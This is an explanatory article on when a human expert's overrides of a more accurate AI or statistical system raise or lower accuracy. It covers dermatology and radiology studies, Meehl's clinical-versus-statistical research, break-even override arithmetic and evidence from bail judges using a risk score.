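# When expert overrides of a more accurate AI system lower overall accuracy

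## What it means for an expert to override an AI system

Hospitals, courts and other institutions that use an AI system to answer questions about individual cases usually let a human expert make the final decision. The expert sees the system's answer and may accept or reject it. Rejecting it is called an override.

Suppose a dermatologist reads a short case description and decides which of two forms of rosacea, a chronic inflammation of the facial skin, the patient has. An AI system that answers such questions more accurately than dermatologists do then gives the other form, which is correct, but she keeps her own answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) observed decisions like this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. For each of 16 dermatology questions, 46 physicians gave a first answer, saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited,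 and could then revise their own. In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer was wrong and the system's was right. In 61 of those 171, the physician did not switch to the right answer.

These physicians had the final say, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% without the system to 82.6% with it. But the study's counts imply that the system alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. When does letting an expert overrule a more accurate system make the final answers more accurate?

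### Terms

The examples below all concern a program that reads head scans for bleeding.

- System: the AI or statistical model whose answer is under review. Here it is the program.
- Reviewer: the person who may accept or replace the system's answer, such as the radiologist who signs the report.
- Override: the reviewer's decision to replace or reject the system's answer after seeing it. The program reports no bleeding and the radiologist writes "bleeding".
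- Corrective override: an override that replaces a wrong answer with a right one. The patient was in fact bleeding.
- Harmful override: an override that replaces a right answer with a wrong one. There was no bleeding, and the patient now faces treatment for nothing.
- Accuracy: the share of cases with a correct answer, written *a* for the system and *r* for the reviewer working alone. A program that is right on 90 of 100 scans has *a* = 0.90, and a radiologist who would be right on 80 of them without it has *r* = 0.80.
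- Calibrated: said of confidence that matches frequency. If the program attaches 80% confidence to 50 of its answers and 40 of them are right, its confidence is calibrated at that level.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, which is neither corrective nor harmful. In the dermatology study, 31 overrides were corrective and 67 were harmful. In six of the harmful overrides, the physician had first given the same right answer as the system and then switched to a wrong one.

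Oversight includes more than overriding. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. In their account, a person can intervene by correcting an output, halting a process, passing a decision up the hierarchy or having the system retrained. Overrides belong to what they call real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight covers many cases together, such as when a developer notices that a system's performance has drifted over several months. A profession could be bad at overriding single outputs and still be good at noticing drift, so evidence about overrides does not settle whether people should oversee AI systems at all.

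Gaube and colleagues also rank the goals an institution may set for its overseers by difficulty. The least demanding is that a person takes over when the system breaks down. A harder one is that the person detects wrong outputs. The hardest is that the person and system together outperform either alone, which many researchers call complementarity. Physicians in the dermatology study detected some of the system's errors but did not achieve complementarity.

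### Three arrangements of review

Under *replacement*, the reviewer's answer takes the place of the system's. The physicians in the dermatology study worked this way, and so does a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report. The final accuracy on overridden cases is the reviewer's accuracy on those cases.

Under a *veto*, the reviewer can reject the system's answer but cannot supply another, and a default applies. A pharmacist who blocks a dose that a program recommends may leave the patient on the old dose until a physician looks at the chart. Even if the pharmacist is right that the new dose was wrong, the old dose may be wrong too, so the outcome depends on how good the default is. For a yes-or-no question whose default is the opposite answer, a veto has the same effect as a replacement. They differ when there are more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can know that an answer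 is wrong without knowing which of the others is right.

Under *pooling*, the reviewer's opinion is one input among several. A panel votes, or a formula averages the reviewer's estimate with the system's. Because a dissenting reviewer can't decide the result alone, pooling reduces both the harm from their mistakes and the benefit of their insights. Pooling is not strictly an override, but it is effectively replacement when the reviewer's opinion gets nearly all the weight.

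In any of these arrangements, the reviewer may commit to an answer before seeing the system's, or may see the system's answer first. Everett and colleagues tested both orders with physicians in a 2026 randomized trial. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better in either order than with conventional resources, but the collaboration was not automatically better than the AI alone.

### Clinical against statistical prediction

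Researchers were comparing experts with formulas long before present-day AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* whether a clinician who weighs the facts about a person informally predicts that person's future better than a formula or a table of past frequencies does. In this literature, "clinical" means any informal human judgment, including that of parole boards and college counsellors.

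One of the studies he reviewed came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 scored Illinois parolees on 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the prisoner's age, and just counted the favourable ones. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduce Meehl's figures. When two prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count. When they predicted failure they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also set doubtful cases aside, while the count covered everyone. (The result depends somewhat on where one draws the line: Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, uses a cut-off of ten favourable factors and gives the count 86% on successes and 51% on failures, which only ties the better psychiatrist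 on failures.)

In another study, by Theodore Sarbin, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 freshmen using test scores, questionnaires and an interview with each student. A clerk entered only each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into an equation. The equation's predictions correlated 0.45 with the men's actual grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors' predictions.

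Meehl counted between 16 and 20 studies comparing expert judgment with statistical prediction, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were, and in all but one the statistical method did about as well or better. Grove and Meehl (1996) later withdrew the exception in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, because that study's statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie. In *Science* in 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that the statistical method had equaled or beaten expert judgment in virtually all of the nearly 100 comparisons made in the social sciences by then.

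The meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, published in full in 2000, covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%. The statistical method was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were ties. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's data and more, and the formula never had more data than the clinicians. Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature in the 8 exceptions that might point to a field in which clinicians excel, but found none. The clinicians' experience made little or no difference to the results.

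Recht explains this record by arguing that the terms of the comparison nearly determine who wins. Meehl considered questions with a few possible outcomes, gave both sides the same data, and scored them on their average success. Suppose that 70 of every 100 prisoners with a certain record complete parole. A rule that predicts success for all 100 is right 70 times. An expert who predicts failure for 20 of them, using only that same record, can expect to be right about 56 of the other 80 and 6 of the 20, or 62 in all. Overriding the rule improves expected accuracy only if the expert knows some further fact that bears on the case. In Meehl's well-known example, that fact is a broken leg, which will keep a man from his usual Friday film. Because Meehl's comparisons were set up this way, the historical record is a weaker guide to open-ended questions, where Meehl himself thought clinical expertise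 indispensable.

A clinician who is less accurate than a formula overall could still catch some of its mistakes, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show whether letting the clinician correct the formula would help. In a study by Melton that Meehl described, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen, and eleven of them were less accurate than a two-variable equation. When counsellors knew the equation's result before predicting, they still tended to be less accurate than the equation, though the difference was only of borderline significance. Melton also found that the poor predictors caught up with the good ones once they could use the statistical table. The dermatologists of 2026 show both effects again, since they became more accurate when they saw the system's answer but remained less accurate than the system alone.

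### Why institutions keep a human final say

Accountability is one reason to let an expert override an AI system. Patients and defendants harmed by a wrong decision expect a person to answer for it, and Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as both a safety measure and a pillar of accountability for AI. They also warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they lack the means to prevent.

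Legal and payment rules also favor keeping a human in charge. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In American medicine, epocrates, a clinical reference service, notes that regulation and liability rules are based on having a human supervisor, and that there is no reimbursement category for care without a clinician. A hospital would therefore have trouble billing for an AI system's unsupervised work, even if it was convinced that the system worked better alone.

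People also fear rare failures. A system that scores well for a year can still fail badly when its inputs change, when someone attacks it, or when a patient is unlike anyone in its training data. On this point, professional bodies appeal to clinical judgment and human contact. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, as saying that "physicians have to be in the loop". The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making".

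Some of the resistance probably comes from distrust. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. About 75% of studies on the subject find this tendency, most strongly among highly trained experts, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The figure comes from *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predict that physicians who correct AI will soon make care worse in some areas. Two of the co-authors have a financial stake in the matter. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

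### Reviewing an argument and reviewing an answer

A formula like Burgess's gave a parole board a number without reasons. A reviewer who gets a bare answer can do little more than compare it with their own view and with the system's past record. Current AI systems can also supply an AI argument, meaning the reasons, steps or evidence offered for the conclusion. The reviewer can then open the cited guideline or check whether one step follows from another, and may learn a fact they had missed.

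An override is also harder to judge when the system cites sources for its answer. A reviewer who rejects a right diagnosis because the citation does not support it has reasoned carefully but made a harmful override. A wrong diagnosis can also come with a citation that seems to fit. In the dermatology study, the physicians judged whether each source supported the system's answer. The system was right on 92.9% of questions where a majority of the raters saw support, against 65.8% where they did not, so the citations were informative. But they also misled some physicians. When the system was wrong and the physician had started out right, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who saw support kept it in only 8 of 23.

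The numbers are small, and the study doesn't show how the same physicians would have treated the answers without citations, because all of them saw citations. Physicians already inclined to defer may also have read the sources more generously, but a drop from 92% to 35% is hard to explain by that alone.

### Average accuracy and kinds of case

On defined tasks, AI systems now often outperform specialists. In the dermatology study, Llama-4 Scout with a tool for searching medical texts scored 87.5%, against 70.8% for unaided physicians. The model is free to download and was much weaker than the best available in 2026. Emanuel and his co-authors cite a larger gap. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

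Higher average accuracy on a test does not show that an AI system is more accurate on every kind of case. The dermatology questions were multiple-choice and came from public collections that may have been in the model's training data. The same search tool, running on Llama 4, scored 62.2% on open-ended questions about case reports from after the model's training, although the change of format makes this score hard to compare with the multiple-choice one. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports a similar weakness in triage, which is deciding how urgently a patient needs care and what kind. Most of the models matched clinicians on the original cases but lost accuracy when the researchers altered them. Medical Economics mentions a few recent studies in which physicians alone equalled or beat AI, including work on patients with atypical features.

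A reviewer who is less accurate than the system overall can still be more accurate on some kinds of cases. Suppose that 90 of 100 cases are ordinary and 10 are unusual. The system is right on 86 of the ordinary cases and 4 of the unusual ones, so *a* = 0.90. The reviewer would be right on 72 and 8, so *r* = 0.80. If the reviewer overrides the system at every disagreement, the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 80. Overriding only on the unusual cases would raise it to 94, but the reviewer would have to know which ten those are.

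## The arithmetic of an override

Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a head scan shows bleeding, correctly on 90% of scans (*a* = 0.90), and a reviewer working alone would answer correctly on 80% (*r* = 0.80). If we assume for now that their errors are independent, the reviewer would be right on 80% of the scans the system gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong. Out of 100 scans, on average, both would be right on 72, only the system on 18, only the reviewer on 8, and neither on 2.

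| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| System wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

When two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, one of them must be right. The reviewer and the system therefore disagree on 26 scans, the 18 that only the system gets right and the 8 that only the reviewer gets right. If she overrides the system at every disagreement, she corrects 8 errors and introduces 18, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. This equals her own accuracy because every final answer is hers.

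She cannot tell this from her usual performance. She is right on 80% of all scans but on only 8 of the 26 disagreements, or 31%. The disagreements are unrepresentative of her work because they are the scans on which a more accurate source contradicts her.

### The identity R − Ω = a − r

The system-only-right share, R, is the most harm that replacing the system's answers with the reviewer's could do. The reviewer-only-right share, Ω, is the most good it could do. In the table R is 18% and Ω is 8%. They differ by 10 points, which is also the gap between the two accuracies, and the match holds for any reviewer and any system. Let B be the share of cases on which both are right. The system is right when both are right or when it alone is right, and the same goes for the reviewer:

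*a* = B + R

*r* = B + Ω

Subtracting one line from the other cancels B and gives R − Ω = *a* − *r*. The most harm overriding can do therefore exceeds the most benefit it can bring by exactly the accuracy gap. This holds however much the two sets of errors overlap, so they don't need to be independent.

The overlap does change the sizes of R and Ω. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measure it as C, the share of cases both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. Then Ω = *r*(1 − *a*) − C and R = *a*(1 − *r*) − C. A higher C reduces both by the same amount, so their difference does not change. With accuracies of 90% and 80%, the overlap can range from complete to none.

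| Cases in 100 on which both are wrong | Ω | R | R − Ω | Accuracy if someone always picked the right party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the reviewer misses everything the system misses) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| 2 (independent errors) | 8 | 18 | 10 | 98% |
| 0 (they are never wrong together) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 100% |

The last column, *a* + Ω, is an upper limit on accuracy. Only someone who knew which party was right in every disagreement could reach it.

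Shi and colleagues measured these shares on 3,957 questions like those people face when overseeing AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Committees of three raters recruited online were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of the questions and only the model on 15.5%, so the difference equals the accuracy gap of 2.8 points. Someone who always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%, which is 12.7 points above the model alone. The possible gain from overrides can therefore be several times larger than the accuracy gap, but the identity alone does not show whether anyone can achieve it.

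If the reviewer overrides the system at a random half of the 26 disagreements, she can expect to correct 4 errors and introduce 9, lowering accuracy by 5 points. Overriding at a random share *s* of disagreements changes expected accuracy by −*s*(*a* − *r*), which is never positive when the system is more accurate. If she cannot tell her good overrides from her bad ones, she should make none. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a bias towards accepting the AI's advice likewise improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person.

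### The break-even rule

Most reviewers override selectively, and three rates describe how well they do it. The hit rate *h* is the share of the system's wrong answers that the reviewer overrides, and the false alarm rate *f* is the share of its right answers that she overrides. The repair rate *c* is the chance that her replacement for a wrong answer is right. On a yes-or-no question *c* is 1, since the only alternative to a wrong answer is the right one.

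The system is wrong on a share 1 − *a* of cases. The reviewer overrides a fraction *h* of these and repairs a fraction *c* of the ones she overrides, which adds (1 − *a*)·*h*·*c* to accuracy. The system is right on a share *a*. She overrides a fraction *f* of these, and every one of them becomes an error, which subtracts *a*·*f*. Therefore

net change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)·*h*·*c* − *a*·*f*

and overriding raises accuracy only if

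*h*·*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

The reviewer who overrides at every disagreement has a hit rate of 80% (8 of the system's 10 errors) and a false alarm rate of 20% (18 of its 90 right answers). The ratio of the two is 4, but with a 90% accurate system it must exceed 9 for her overrides to raise overall accuracy. If she kept catching 80% of the errors, she would have to cut her false alarm rate below 8.9%.

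*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same rule for chains of language-model calls in which a later call can revise an earlier answer, and notes that the requirement rises steeply with the accuracy of the answers under review. The table below gives the requirement for four systems on yes-or-no questions. Its last two columns apply to one reviewer with a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a ratio of 10.

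| System's accuracy | Ratio the reviewer must exceed | False alarm rate that cancels a perfect hit rate | Change made by a reviewer with *h* = 50%, *f* = 5% | Share of her overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 25% | +6.0 points | 71% |
| 90% | 9 | 11.1% | +0.5 points | 53% |
| 95% | 19 | 5.3% | −2.25 points | 34% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% | −4.45 points | 9% |

A reviewer can help one generation of a model and harm the next without getting any worse at her job, because as the system improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly change. With a 99% accurate system, a reviewer who corrected every error would still lower accuracy if she also overrode 2% of the right answers.

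A hospital could easily miss the point at which this reviewer's overrides start to lower accuracy. When it replaces an 80% accurate system with a 90% one and then a 95% one, accuracy after her overrides still rises, from 86% to 90.5% to 92.75%. But with the last system, her overrides introduce more errors than they correct. The hospital would see this only if it compared her results with the system's unreviewed answers.

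In an example from Reitich, the language model Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again after seeing worked solutions from a weaker model, Mistral. On the second pass, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (about 40%) but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones (about 27%), so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. The correction rate was 1.5 times the error rate, but it had to be 5.2 times as high for accuracy to stay the same. Mistral alone was right on only 34.6% of the same problems. If Llama had started at that accuracy, the same two rates would have raised it by about 16 points.

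Assuming that *h* and *f* stay fixed from one model to the next is a simplification. A better system's remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower *h*. People may also defer more to a system they know to be good, which would lower both *h* and *f*. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people saw the verdicts of a fictitious lie detector that was either 54% or 89% accurate, and were told which. They followed the accurate detector more often, but their revisions still made its results worse, while the inaccurate detector's results hardly changed. The participants were members of the public, and untrained people detect lies at about chance level, so an expert's false alarm rate might well be lower.

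Merali (2025) found a similar pattern in professional work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed tasks with one of 13 language models. Models trained with more computing power produced better output on their own, but the quality of the work people produced with them stayed flat. Graders marked whole pieces of work and the study did not count overrides, so the result is consistent with the break-even rule but does not test it.

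Estimating *h* and *f* requires a record of each answer before and after review. Totals are not enough because very different reviewers can produce the same totals, as Reitich shows with a published result on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems, and after reviewing its own answers it had 183 right. The review could have corrected none of the nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled seventeen.

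### More than half of overrides must be right

On a yes-or-no question every override is either corrective or harmful. Accuracy therefore rises exactly when more than half of all overrides are right.

This is the break-even rule again, in a form that needs no knowledge of *a*. The threshold stays at one half however good the system is, but a better system makes it harder to meet. In the table above, the reviewer with a fixed hit rate and false alarm rate is right in 71% of her overrides of the 80% system and in 9% of her overrides of the 99% system. For a single case, the rule tells her to override only if she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right there, having taken into account how seldom it is wrong. (It also counts all errors as equally bad. If missing a haemorrhage is worse than raising a false alarm, the threshold moves away from one half.)

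Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a version of the result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* for reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the system's. If the system is more accurate than the reviewer, and the reviewer never abandons an answer they both gave, the final decisions are more accurate than either one's answers alone if and only if more than half of the overrides are right.

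They also counted overrides in seven clinical studies. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI system. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, and the system was right 80% of the time. They overrode it correctly 203 times and incorrectly 249 times, so 45% of their overrides were right, and their final accuracy was 77%. They corrected two thirds of the system's errors (their hit rate) but also rejected a fifth of its right answers (their false alarm rate). The ratio of hit rate to false alarm rate was 3.3, and they needed 4.1 to match the system's accuracy.

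The AI system was more accurate than the clinicians in three more of the seven studies, and overrides lowered accuracy in all three. Clinicians were right in 41% of their overrides on heartbeat tracings, 37% on the risk of bleeding in endoscopy videos, and 48% on inflammatory lesions of the small bowel. In the small-bowel study, the correct overrides nearly offset the wrong ones, and accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. In the remaining three studies, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the system on their own, and the final decisions were more accurate than either.

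### Questions with many possible answers

Diagnosis and dosing usually allow more than two possible answers, so a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, and *c* falls below 1. The identity R − Ω = *a* − *r* still holds because it depends only on which answers are right. The net-change formula also holds, but its result now depends on *c*. If a system is 90% accurate, a reviewer with a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5% raises accuracy by half a percentage point if she always finds the right replacement, but lowers it by the same amount if she finds it four times in five.

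*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) includes a formula with the same structure for a language model that regenerates its chemical claims whenever a checker flags them. The formula has separate terms for detecting an error and repairing it. If the checker flags an error without supplying the correct reference value, the model has to guess again. Its chance of guessing right is close to zero for a rare fact it never learned, so catching more of these errors barely improves accuracy.

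The one-half rule becomes more lenient when an override can replace one wrong answer with another. Such an override doesn't change accuracy, so corrective overrides only need to outnumber harmful ones. If 100 overrides included 40 corrective, 25 harmful and 35 neutral ones, they would add 15 correct answers overall, even though fewer than half were right.

The physicians in the dermatology study fell well short of the break-even ratio of 7. Their 31 corrective overrides fixed 34% of the system's errors, while their 67 harmful ones overturned 10% of its correct answers, a ratio of 3.2. To break even, they could have made only 31 harmful overrides.

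In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) count overrides the same way for language models on 150 competition mathematics problems. The answer under review is the one a model gives most often in 16 attempts. When that answer was wrong, the right one appeared among the 16 attempts only 43% of the time. Even a reviewer with perfect judgment would therefore leave more than half of the errors uncorrected if she could only choose among the model's answers.

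They then tried methods that could introduce new answers, and accepted a replacement only if enough of eight further attempts agreed on it. When the attempts were programs that the model wrote and ran, requiring five to agree produced 2.81 corrective overrides and 0.67 harmful ones per 100 problems. Requiring six eliminated the harmful overrides and left 2.59 corrective ones. When the attempts came from a less accurate model, harmful overrides outnumbered corrective ones at thresholds of five and six, and the reverse was true at seven and eight. This is consistent with the arithmetic for a weak reviewer that overrides only when very sure. The evidence is thin, though, because the confidence interval for the change in accuracy included zero at every threshold, and unanimous overrides by less accurate models occurred on just two problems.

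### How the three conditions depend on one another

Arguments for expert review commonly cite three conditions that would justify it: the expert can detect the system's errors, errs on different cases from the system, or is stronger where the system fails. These conditions are not interchangeable. The expert's own answers can improve accuracy only if the expert and the system err on different cases. Detecting the system's errors and being stronger on a known kind of case are ways to achieve that improvement.

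If Ω is zero, the reviewer would, on her own, get every case wrong that the system gets wrong, so her initial answers cannot correct any of its errors. She can correct the system only by changing her mind after first agreeing with its wrong answer, perhaps because the reasons it offers turn out to be bad. In a study of spinal X-rays, Campagner and colleagues found that such reversals accounted for 10 of the 55 corrective overrides. But in another 16 cases, the orthopaedists abandoned an answer that they and the system both had right. In the MRI study, only one of the 203 corrective overrides came from a reversal.

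An Ω above zero is still not enough for overrides to raise accuracy when a single reviewer gives only a verdict. With independent errors, the reviewer could correct 8 of the system's 10 errors, but would also disagree with it in 18 cases where it is right. A verdict alone doesn't show which of these 26 disagreements are the 8 corrections, so the overrides can only be accepted all together, rejected all together or picked at random. Rejecting them all gives the highest accuracy. Improving on that requires some further information about which cases to override. Several reviewers could provide it, since the number who dissent is informative.

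**A sign in the case.** The scan may be blurred where the program reports bleeding, or the patient may have a metal implant that produces a similar shadow. Suppose such signs appear in 5 of the system's 10 errors and 3 of its 90 right answers. Overriding the system on those 8 scans corrects 5 errors and introduces 3, which raises accuracy from 90% to 92%. The reviewer's ratio is 15, above 9, even though she misses half the errors and is less accurate than the system overall.

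Sometimes the reviewer sees nothing wrong with a particular answer but knows that the system does badly on cases of that type. The identity applies to each group of cases separately. In the earlier example of 90 ordinary and 10 unusual cases, overriding at every disagreement gains 4 right answers among the unusual cases and loses 14 among the ordinary ones. To keep the gain without the loss, she needs to recognize which cases are unusual and know from past results that she judges them better than the system does.

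Even a verdict alone can help show which overrides to accept, because the reviewer may be right more often when she overrides in one direction than in the other. Suppose that on 10 of the 26 disagreements she reports bleeding and the system does not, and she is right on 6 of them. On the other 16 she is right only twice. A rule that accepts her overrides only when she reports bleeding corrects 6 of the system's errors and introduces 4 new ones. Choosing this rule requires records of how earlier disagreements turned out.

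Whichever mark the reviewer uses, a net gain from her own answers implies that Ω is above zero, because each correction is a case on which she is right and the system is wrong. But an Ω above zero does not guarantee a net gain. If a hospital shows that its radiologists and its program miss different bleeds, it has shown that a gain is possible, but not how anyone would know which bleeds those are.

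If the reviewer's errors and the system's are independent, her confidence can help identify the disagreements in which she is likely to be right. If she is 95% confident on some scans, her confidence is calibrated, and the system is right on 90% of them, then she is right in about two thirds of the disagreements. Without independence, her confidence doesn't guarantee this. For example, she might be 95% confident on each of 100 scans and right on 95, while the system disagrees with her on 8, including all 5 on which she is wrong. She would then be right in 3 of the 8 disagreements, even though her confidence is perfectly calibrated across the 100 scans.

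In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules for answering yes-or-no questions from the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident. They prove that any such rule will in some settings be less accurate than even the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The exception is when a party assigns a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because a calibrated party who does so is never wrong. It is therefore safe to let a calibrated reviewer override the AI only when she is certain.

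The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee across settings, so a rule that fails in some settings may still do well in the one at hand. To find out, an institution needs data that record both parties' answers alongside the correct ones, because the parties' confidence does not show how these are related. According to Peng and colleagues, methods of combining judgments succeed elsewhere because the errors are independent or because the methods learn from such data. They add that nobody can generally ensure that a person's errors are independent of an algorithm's.

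Even data on how both the humans and the AI answered the same questions may not show when an override would help. In the study by Shi and colleagues, overrides had a large potential benefit, since the committees were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of the questions. The researchers used part of their data to fit rules for choosing between the two, such as taking the more confident answer or using the committee's answer when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better party alone. In a separate attempt, a language model chose between the committee and the AI based on each question's content. This scored about one percentage point below the AI alone, a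 difference within the range of chance.

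## How overrides have changed accuracy in courts and clinics

To tell whether an override corrected an error or caused one, we need to know whether the answer the expert rejected was right, and courts often can't find out. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up for trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures the effect of judges' overrides despite this gap, and it provides the best evidence so far on how overrides affect accuracy in a working institution.

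### Bail judges and a risk score

The data come from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where bail judges decide whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. Before each decision, the judge receives an algorithm's recommendation. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention when the new-arrest score is 6, which happens in about 16% of cases. Judges may legally consider only these two risks, which the researchers together call misconduct, so the researchers can score every override by the same standard.

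Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those whom it would have detained, so they overrode it in 18% of all cases. (A defendant who could not pay the bail that the judge set counts as detained.)

A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about which defendants are risky, or only because she wants to release more or fewer people than it does. Leniency isn't a measure of skill at prediction, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how often the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. At equal release rates, for every person she releases against the algorithm's ranking, she detains another whom it ranked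 as safer. If she tends to choose wrongly in these cases, such misconduct is more common among the people she releases than among those the algorithm would have released.

Comparing a judge with the algorithm is difficult because the judge has jailed some of the people the algorithm would release. Suppose each would release 80 of 100 defendants, but only 70 people are on both lists. Outcomes exist for all 80 people the judge released, but for only 70 of the algorithm's 80. The judge had reasons for jailing the other ten, so they may differ from the 70, and assuming they would have behaved like the average of the 70 could bias the comparison. This is called the selection problem. If the jailed defendants' behavior could have ranged from all good to all bad, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

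The court's rota helps fill the gap. Judges rotate through shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. On average, then, the judges see the same mix of defendants, but some release many more than others. If a judge released everyone whose risk score fell below some cut-off, her cases would show directly how often that group misbehaves. Such judges are rare at the higher cut-offs, so the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate for the group against her release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for many cut-offs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate the judges used.

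At equal release rates, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. The judges released 83% of defendants, so for every 100 defendants, about two more were released and committed misconduct. Because the algorithm would have jailed the same number of people, about two more were also jailed who would not have committed misconduct.

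Angelova and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse even than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. This is what the researchers mean by calling most override decisions no better than random. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the city had released everyone. The 69% figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 42% or as high as 97%. The 90% figure is more precise, with a standard error of 6 points.

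By the same estimates, the algorithm, a simple points system, was not a strong predictor either. Among the people it recommended for release, 13.8% would have misbehaved, less than a percentage point below the rate for everyone. Most of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. A machine-learning model that the researchers built from the same facts would have lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points on average, and an estimated 95% of the judges did worse than that model.

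The estimates depend on extending a line beyond most of the data. To check them, the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The researchers also tested whether judges might look unskilled because they were pursuing some other goal, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed hearings. The results were similar when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society.

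Making judges defer to algorithms more often may not help by itself. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* covers bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, they were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates changed little.

### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for single judges were too noisy to identify the best 10%, so Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The low-skill group contained judges with at least a 90% probability of having done worse than the algorithm. The high-skill group contained the rest, so it may include some judges who did not beat the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 1.5 points below the algorithm's level in the high-skill group and 3.5 points above it in the low-skill group. A judge's results in the first half of her cases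 predicted her results in the second half, so the differences were not just luck.

High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and at similar risk scores, and they gave much the same weight to the facts that it uses. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two sets of predicted decisions led to nearly the same misconduct rates. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, while the low-skill judges' were worse. The difference presumably came from facts that the judges had and the algorithm did not.

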